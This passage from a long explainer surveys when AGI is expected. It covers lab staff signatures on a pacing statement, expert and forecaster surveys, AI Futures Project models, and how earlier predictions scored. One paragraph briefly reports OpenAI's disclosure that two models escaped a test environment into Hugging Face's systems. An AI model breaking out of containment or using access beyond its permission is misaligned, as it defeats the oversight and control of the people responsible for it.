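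The statement's most important sentence about timelines is that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Signatories don't have to share that belief. The statement doesn't define "close", and even someone who thinks such automation is unlikely to be close could accept "could be". The signatories themselves claim that there is "a real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. thezvi, who strongly supports the statement, concludes that many lab employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some signatories' comments fit that description, but the text they all signed is much more cautious.

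On the first day, the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Two days later it had 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). It had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote *Open letters about AI development* (2026), which also notes that Ilya Sutskever had signed.

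The first-day copy lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 came from smaller AI companies and a few large ones, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Trask counted slightly more names that evening and compared them with the number of employees on LinkedIn. The last column below is a rough update to 2 August, assuming the mix of employers stayed the same.

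| Company | Signatories, evening of 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn | Share that signed | Estimated share by 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 2% |

The figure for DeepMind is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud. Trask gave no figure for Meta, and thezvi pointed out that xAI was missing from the list. The signatories also include recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, so the list covers a wider range of jobs than the interview study. Senior people seem to have signed at a much higher rate than everyone else.

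### Why a signature is not a forecast

Several signatories said in their comments that they were not endorsing a prediction. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, began hers with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure whether automated research was the right thing for the government to focus on. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

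Their position makes sense under a wide range of timelines. Like the mayor in Ord's volcano example, someone who sees only a one-in-ten chance of runaway AI research within five years has good reason to prepare for it. Someone whose median estimate for AGI is 2045 could sign for the same reason.

A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Some employees with very short timelines will not have signed because they oppose regulation, worry about their careers or never got round to it. The share of staff who signed depends on willingness to sign as well as beliefs, so we can't infer from it how many expect AGI soon. For example, if half of all staff expect AGI within three years, and 6% of them and 2% of everyone else sign, the total is 4%. The total is also 4% if only a fifth of staff expect AGI that soon, and 12% of them and 2% of everyone else sign.

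For the same reason, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't show that Anthropic's staff expect AGI sooner. Both companies endorsed the statement, but Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed it, which may have made signing feel safer or more expected there.

People may have signed because they were worried about controlling the models they already had, regardless of when they expected AGI. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that the incident seems to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs.

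### The comments that name a date

The comments are better evidence than the signatures, because people could say what they believed. akrolsmir copied all 70, and only a handful mention a length of time. Michael Tontchev, who leads a safety evaluations team at Meta, wrote that superhuman AI was likely to arrive "within 3-10 years", which means between 2029 and 2036. No other commenter gives their own dated forecast for anything like AGI. His range includes both the end of Hassabis's window and Karpathy's date of about 2035.

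An anonymous Anthropic employee said the debate inside the companies was about whether AI would be "advancing itself past our control in two years or four". If this is a fair description, staff are debating whether this will happen in 2028 or 2030. But it is one person's impression, and may reflect the views of their team more than those of a company with thousands of employees.

Other time frames in the comments are looser. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, wrote that many researchers considered recursive self-improvement plausible within the next few years. Both were reporting other people's opinions, and "plausible" can describe an event with only a 10% chance of happening. Mathieu Lariviere, also at Meta, called the next five years "the critical window", which sounds more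 like a deadline for preparations than a forecast.

None of the 70 commenters argued that AGI was decades away, but people who thought so had less reason to sign, let alone comment. The comments that describe surprise are more informative. Matthew Rahtz of Google had worked on evaluating AI capabilities for three years and was still shocked by the recent pace. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that progress was a lot faster than he had thought even a year earlier. Stephanie Chan of Google had repeatedly updated her predictions and still found progress faster than she expected. Their timelines have presumably shortened, though none of them says when they previously expected AGI or when they expect it now.

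### Two polls outside the frontier labs

Two small polls included direct questions about AGI dates. Both were at organisations that work closely on advanced AI but are not frontier labs.

The first was at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London. In April 2023, 23 of its employees responded to an internal survey, and 18 of them answered the question about AGI. Each person's median fell between 2027 and 2035, and most chose either 2030 or 2035 (Conjecture, 2023). Many were very unsure. When asked for the date by which AGI was 75% likely, they typically answered 2039, but answers ranged from 2029 to 2300.

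Conjecture used the definition of AGI from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, so that it could compare its staff with the site's users. But Maris Sala, who ran the poll, thought the users' forecast of 2031 had probably anchored the staff's answers. The response rate is unknown because Conjecture didn't publish how many people it employed. The staff were also an unusual group, since their median estimate of the chance that uncontrolled AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 70%. Few people who think AGI is a century away would join such a company. The poll is now more useful as history than as evidence about 2026, because it predates almost all of the progress that lab staff now cite.

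Jurkovic ran the second poll, of METR staff, while he was an intern there. He reported that more than half of METR's employees had a median estimate for AGI before the end of 2030. He defined AGI as AI that could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023, which is close to the AI Futures Project's test. He admitted that the method "wasn't super robust" and guessed that the true share was around 80%. He did not publish the number of answers or the individual dates, and it is unclear from his post when he asked.

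METR's staff measure what AI can do, so they probably know the evidence as well as most people in the labs, and they don't hold frontier lab shares that might bias them. But they also chose to work on the dangers of advanced AI, which someone who expects AGI very late would be less likely to do. A reader raised the separate problem that people disagree about how hard the remote jobs in the definition are, so two people can give different dates even if they expect the same progress in AI. The reader suggested asking instead when AI would substantially speed up AI research.

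### A survey that would settle the matter

A useful survey would need only about 400 randomly chosen employees at each of the five frontier labs to estimate a percentage at each company to within about five points. An outside polling organisation would draw the names from staff lists, with separate samples for researchers, engineers and everyone else. It would also have to guarantee anonymity, since nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories of Pacing the Frontier withheld their names.

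A high response rate would matter more than a large sample. If 24% of staff took part, as at Anthropic, a result of 91% could mean that anywhere from 22% to 98% of the whole company agrees, depending on what the others think. If 70% took part, the same result would narrow the range to 64–94%. The pollsters could narrow it further by paying a random sample of those who hadn't replied to answer a single question.

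The questionnaire should name several milestones instead of asking about "AGI". The Automated Coder, 95% of remote jobs and HLMI would cover most of the range. "This has already happened" should be an explicit option, since Conjecture's question allowed that answer but Sala doubted that everyone had noticed. Respondents should also say whether their date assumes that no government slows AI down.

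Sarma and colleagues find that changes in wording can shift experts' answers substantially. The pollsters could therefore ask half the sample for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone, and the other half for their probabilities for the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035. Any difference between the halves would show roughly how far to trust either version. Sarma and colleagues also point out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. It would help to add a few questions about the coming year, like the one in METR's 2026 survey that asked respondents how much AI would raise the value of their work by March 2027. The pollsters could then check whether people who expect AGI early were also too optimistic about the short term.

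Researchers should survey the same lab staff every year, including those who leave. Labs hire so quickly that a company's average predicted date could change a lot without anyone changing their mind. Following people who leave would also help explain the mixed views Field and colleagues found when they interviewed former lab staff, who may have become more sceptical after leaving or left because they already were. Academics in the same research areas should answer the same questions, so that differences in definition aren't mistaken for differences in belief.

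The labs themselves are probably the main obstacle to a staff survey, because investors and politicians would study the results closely. Anthropic has already published its employees' answers to similar questions. It could ask them when they expect AGI in its next survey, without waiting for its competitors.

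## What surveys and forecasters outside the labs expect

People outside the frontier labs have given dates for AGI that range from 2027 to the next century. Their views are better documented than those of lab staff, because researchers have surveyed thousands of experts using fixed definitions, and some forecasters publish every step of their reasoning. But this evidence goes out of date quickly. The largest survey is more than three years old, and one of the best-known forecasting groups moved its dates later and then much earlier within twelve months.

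### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. People with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average person contacted, so the sample over-represents less established researchers.

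Of those who replied, 1,714 answered a question about HLMI, the strict milestone that covers every task. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The same question had given a 50% date of 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The date then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out.

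Answers about concrete tasks changed far less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Respondents seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of any particular obstacle.

Another 774 people in the survey answered a very similar question about full automation of labour, which concerns *occupations* instead of tasks. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years after the one for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but deployment can't explain the gap, because respondents to both questions were told to "think feasibility, not adoption".

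The gap exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022 as well. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but the design of the questionnaire may explain part of it. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate probably leads people to give a later date. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could also have widened the gap a little.

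Answers to the HLMI question also depended heavily on its format. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and their combined 50% date was 17 years away, or about 2040. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and their combined 50% date was 34 years away, or about 2057. The widely cited 2047 date combines these two results. The AI Futures Project concludes that most of the experts hadn't thought much about when AGI would arrive, which seems right. The survey is therefore weak evidence against a date such as 2030, though it shows that few published researchers assumed such a date in 2023.

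In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large expert survey. Its respondents answered before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 existed.

A smaller survey in early 2025 covered methods instead of dates. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, polled 475 people, mostly academics, for its presidential panel on the future of AI research. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could hold that view and still expect AGI soon if they also expected researchers to find the missing ideas quickly. Altman combined these two beliefs in his remark about "medium-sized breakthroughs".

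### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most useful recent survey of experts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questions a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers every month. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

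The panel defines AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

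The headline figure of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. Including that chance, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Taking the midpoint between the panel's 50% and 75% dates puts this at about 2057. The forecast is also for when panellists agree that AGI has arrived, which could be years after the system itself. Given the arguments over Astra, such a panel would probably be slow to agree.

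The institute had first asked about AI's impact nine months earlier, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Between the two waves, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Individual forecasts were fairly stable, with 74% of participants staying within one point of their earlier forecast and 11% lowering it by more than a point.

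Superforecasters also expected faster near-term progress than the experts did. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037.

These dates are hard to reconcile with the panel's short-term forecasts. When the survey opened, the record at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling about every seven months, a pace that would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Either experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or many of them answered each question intuitively. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

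### AI safety leaders and forecasting sites

People who work on the dangers of AI expect AGI much earlier. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in the field gave dates for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median was 2033, and half gave dates between 2031 and 2036. The earliest answer was 2027 and the latest was 2045. 22% thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2030, and 73% thought so by 2035.

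This definition includes manual work, so it is harder to meet than the expert panel's in what is probably the most important respect. Several respondents said that including manual jobs made their dates later, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. Yet their median is 17 years earlier than the panel's 2050. The difference must come mainly from who answered. As at Conjecture and METR, people who expect AGI very late are less likely to be in the group. The survey is a fair guide to what the field's leaders believe, but their agreement is poor evidence that they're right.

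Forecasting sites select people differently, since anyone can join. In July 2026, Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI system in early September 2027. Metaculus also has a harder question about the first "general AI system", which must have robotic skills as well. In April 2026, its roughly 1,800 forecasters expected that system in August 2032, according to a copy of the site's figures on Longterm Wiki. Sarma and colleagues note that such forecasts once put AGI about 50 years away. Both 2026 forecasts predate Astra and the autumn's evidence about automated research, so users may well have moved their dates earlier since.

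### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

For a long time, forecasters who wanted more than opinion estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, or to train an AI that could, and then projected when a lab could afford it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used this method in 2020 and got a median of 2050. Tom Davidson later added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and got 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on chips and algorithms.

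The project's own model, published in December 2025, bases its forecast on a benchmark instead of the human brain. The forecasters extend METR's trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete, measured in human working hours. They then guess how long the horizon must be before a lab could do without human programmers.

For example, in April 2026 Kokotajlo guessed that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one year at 80% reliability. If a year is 2,000 working hours and the horizon starts at 1.5 hours, it has to grow about 1,300-fold, which takes 10.4 doublings. He thought each doubling took four months, so reaching one year would take about three and a half years, until autumn 2029.

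His published median was mid-2028, more than a year earlier, because the model lets the doubling time change. AI can speed up the research that improves it. The horizon may also grow faster as it lengthens, because a system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. Shortages of chips, energy or investment would slow the trend. The model runs many simulations with different values for these quantities, and the median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. Some of the values come from data, and the rest are the forecasters' guesses.

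After coding, the model covers "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. When AI matches the best human researcher at this, it becomes what the project calls a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a lab no longer needs people for research. The pace after that depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. For example, if the first doubling took six months and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings would take 27 months instead of 60. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves, progress slows until labs add more computing power.

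In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the project prefers, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2 and thought it would have to reach about 20 for the milestone. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model tracks uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, the milestone would arrive in about May 2028.

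All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is modest evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

### From 2030 to 2027

The project's dates have moved a lot, but less erratically than the press suggested. *AI 2027* described one possible future, in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and gave its numerical forecasts separately. Any single detail of such a story is unlikely. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalled giving its version of the AI's goals perhaps a 10 or 20% chance. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median, but newspapers still confused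 the two a few weeks later.

In December 2025, the new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone, the Automated Coder, became late 2029, and Lifland's became 2032. The forecasts changed mainly because the forecasters decided they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. New evidence about AI played only a small part. Lifland remained very uncertain, giving a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

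Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of this, bringing Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons that began in 2024, so both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. That change alone takes about six months off a simple extrapolation.

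The project's forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was coming even sooner. The August update relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI increased their own productivity. Although the project is independent of the labs, its forecasts therefore depend partly on what lab employees believe.

The August dates were only slightly earlier than April's. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, gave a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered them because they seemed too confident. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

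### The November 2026 update

The group published a much bigger change on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, their nearest equivalent to AGI, would arrive before 2028.

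Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised its researchers. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. Eleven months earlier, they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress.

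They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
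| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they rest heavily on evidence about a single company, and much of that evidence depends on the same recent acceleration. The February date is the most fragile. It comes from the few simulations that predicted something very unlikely under the model, and a surprise that large may mean the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues discuss this possibility at length without reaching a firm conclusion. They also found that the date moved later when they kept only the runs that also matched a lower speedup in May.

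Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the most detailed case against the update, after first largely endorsing METR's findings. He mainly doubts the part of the acceleration attributed to AI. Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers extra computing power for experiments, and doubling the usual growth rate of that computing power could alone have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24. For AI assistance to explain a factor of about 1.6, it would have to make each researcher roughly seven times faster. If it did, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models.

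OpenAI researchers gave far lower figures when the company asked them about such a trade. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speedup of about 1.3 for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 for overall progress. The comparison probably understates the effect because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher. But multiplying his low estimate for AI assistance by his figure for computing power still gives about 1.4, which is within METR's range.

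He also objects, more importantly for AGI, that evidence of AI speeding up AI research doesn't show that an excellent AI researcher would soon become an excellent lawyer or manager, because those jobs may need data that labs can't collect quickly. METR's report doesn't help settle this, so someone could accept the whole update about research in 2027 and still expect AGI years later.

Other outside forecasters moved in the same direction as the project, but not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought some people were overreacting and that many of them should have changed their minds months before. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects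 superintelligence by 2030.

### Matching the dates by definition

The researcher survey's date of 2047 is often compared with a lab leader's 2027, although the first comes from 2023 answers about every human task and the second from 2025 or 2026 answers about mostly cognitive tasks. The table pairs each date with the closest match from the other group.

| What the date refers to | Outside the frontier labs | Inside the frontier labs |
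|---|---|---|
| A basic form of general AI | Metaculus, July 2026: September 2027 | Legg: even odds by 2028 |
| AI that does AI research | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: probably 2027, replacing human researchers | OpenAI: March 2028 target, under human supervision |
| Expert level in nearly all cognitive work | Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% before 2028 | Amodei: even odds by 2027–2029 |
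| The same | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026: 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 | Hassabis: 2028 or 2029 |
| Nearly all jobs, including physical ones | AI safety leaders, February 2026: 2033; Karpathy: about 2035 | No clear match |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues, 2023: 2047 | No clear match |

Outside forecasters and people inside the labs now have nearly the same expectations for basic general AI and automated research. The outside forecasters are slightly bolder about research, since they predict a more capable system than OpenAI is aiming for, and sooner.

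The disagreement over expert-level cognitive work is real, and outsiders are divided too. Amodei's estimate of 2027–2029 is close to the AI Futures Project's and about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's median. His standard, a Nobel Prize winner, is higher than the panel's 90th-percentile professional, so differences in definition can't explain the gap. He is also 90% confident by 2036, while the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance by 2039, so a vague sense of "soon" can't explain it either. The panel's requirements about cost and agreement might account for a few years of the gap.

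Physical work doesn't explain much of the gap either. Moving the safety leaders' median forward by the one to three years that one of them suggested would put it between 2030 and 2032, close to the lab leaders' dates and well before 2050.

Some of the remaining gap may close when the panel next answers the question, since its members last answered it before Astra and METR's report on Anthropic. Recent experience also favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters were the furthest behind over the previous eighteen months, while lab leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But forecasting the next benchmark score is a different skill from judging how long the last obstacles to AGI will take to overcome, and nobody has yet had a chance to show that they can do the latter.

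## How earlier predictions turned out

It is too early to score a forecast of AGI in 2028 or 2050, but the dates for many shorter-range predictions about AI have passed. These can all be judged the same way, by using the forecaster's own wording where possible, choosing a test that the wording supports, and checking that test against what existed on the predicted date. Hedges like "may" matter, because someone who gives an event a 30% chance isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen.

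### Predictions from inside the labs

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores well-known public claims about AI. By September 2026, the site had settled five claims and graded four of them as misses, including predictions by Musk, Amodei and Altman. This is weak evidence about lab leaders in general, because the site picks "the loudest public predictions", and loud predictions tend to be extreme.

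Musk's late-2024 prediction, which the Ledger sums up as "AI smarter than any human by end of 2025", was wrong. Any reasonable test of it would include simple office work. At the end of 2025, the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, was 72.6%, according to the research group Epoch AI.

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, so by September at the latest. He didn't say whose code. In autumn 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt concluded in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that this hadn't happened. Amodei was wrong about the industry and too early even about Anthropic, although AI probably wrote more than half of the code that engineers there added to the company's software. He also said that AI "may" be writing essentially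 all code by March 2026, which is too hedged to score.

Greenblatt points out that the share of code is a poor measure. When AI was writing perhaps most of Anthropic's code, the company's staff estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster.

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. This was most likely to happen in software, but Karpathy later said that coding agents basically didn't work until December 2025. By April 2026 the AI Futures Project thought coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Altman was therefore a few months early about one occupation, which is a mild miss given that he said only that it might happen.

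The Ledger's fourth miss dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, then working partly at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth is a good reason to reject his career advice, but it doesn't show whether he was wrong about performance, because hospitals can keep hiring radiologists after software beats them at reading scans. Any attempt to score AGI forecasts by counting jobs will have the same problem.

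The only hit is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for a gold medal. The Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, who had a bet with Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about whether an AI would win gold. Neither worked at a frontier lab when they made the bet. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at 8%, so both thought it unlikely.

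### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic was the only AI company Greenblatt knew of with an official AGI forecast. In March 2025 it sent policy advice to the White House, and in a blog post about the advice it wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The advice itself uses the weaker phrase "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also states without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", whose term ends in January 2029. The blog post attributes the forecast to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which was much more cautious.

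"We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean 25%. Greenblatt settled on about 50%. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view, but Greenblatt knew of nobody else there, apart from Amodei, who predicted such early dates.

To make the forecast testable, Greenblatt worked out what a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to be able to do:

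- advance AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people could;
- do virtually all the research and development work that people can do remotely, at any given company in most scientific fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would consider the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously still couldn't do these things at the start of July 2027. That gives the forecast two extra months, since he read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year.

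Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. His main reason was METR's trend in time horizons, which suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of about 16 hours with 50% reliability, and 3 hours with 80%, far short of replacing a research engineer. METR's tasks have answers a computer can check and require no knowledge of a particular company, so Greenblatt guessed that the horizon on a lab's own engineering work was about half as long. He also noted that the trend compares AI with good engineers, whereas full automation requires beating the best ones at the hardest tasks.

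Anthropic's best reply would be that AI speeds up its own development, making progress faster than the trend. Greenblatt thought this would happen eventually, but not soon enough. He estimated that making engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up overall progress by only about 70%. After engineering was automated, reaching powerful AI could take another one to four years. A big enough breakthrough could shorten this timeline, but he thought those came about once a decade.

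Greenblatt also wanted a way to check the forecast before 2027, so he compressed the timeline in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, ending with powerful AI in March 2027. On that path, AI would make research engineers almost three times faster by June 2026 and five times faster by September, when it would usually complete tasks that take an engineer many months. By December it would do virtually all research engineering. His own median forecast for December was that AI would make engineers 1.75 times faster and complete tasks that take an engineer nearly a day.

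Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected and slower than Anthropic's forecast required. In August Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speedup for engineers, which was above Greenblatt's figure for December. METR published new measurements of time horizons in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours is two and a half times what Greenblatt's trend predicted at 50% reliability. But halving it for a lab's own work, as he did, gives 20 hours, far short of the "many months" that Anthropic's forecast required.

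Greenblatt's biggest miss was on how much AI would speed up progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimates for Anthropic imply about 1.7. By Greenblatt's own conversion, engineers would have to be ten times faster to produce a factor of 1.7, and none of the estimates is close to that. Perhaps METR's figure is too high, or perhaps AI now helps with much more than engineering. Outsiders can't easily tell, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

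The table sets out how the parts of Anthropic's description and Greenblatt's test stand in December 2026.

| Requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobel-level ability in most fields | Strongest in mathematics, where AI has helped prove new theorems; less clear where answers are hard to check |
| Works through a screen, mouse and keyboard | Largely met |
| Works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks | Met for about a week of software work with checkable results |
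| Works 10 to 100 times faster than people | Several times faster, on tasks it completes |
| Does AI research without human help | Not met |
| Does remote research work in most fields | Not met |
| Does the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs | Not met; Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench at launch |

The speed figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and predates Astra. METR's November tests provide the clearest evidence against full automation of AI research. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

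Under Greenblatt's test, the forecast has almost seven months left. It will probably miss, because AI would have to go from failing all three parts of the test to passing them by July. But the miss now looks likely to be much narrower than he expected. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of 35–65% for top-expert AI before 2028 makes his 6% look too low, even though it covers six more months. Greenblatt had said in advance that if progress landed between the two paths, he would move his own dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later. Amodei's February 2026 forecast had already moved somewhat later.

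### Forecasts for 2025 from outside the labs

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared the answers of 421 forecasters with the results.

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
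| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
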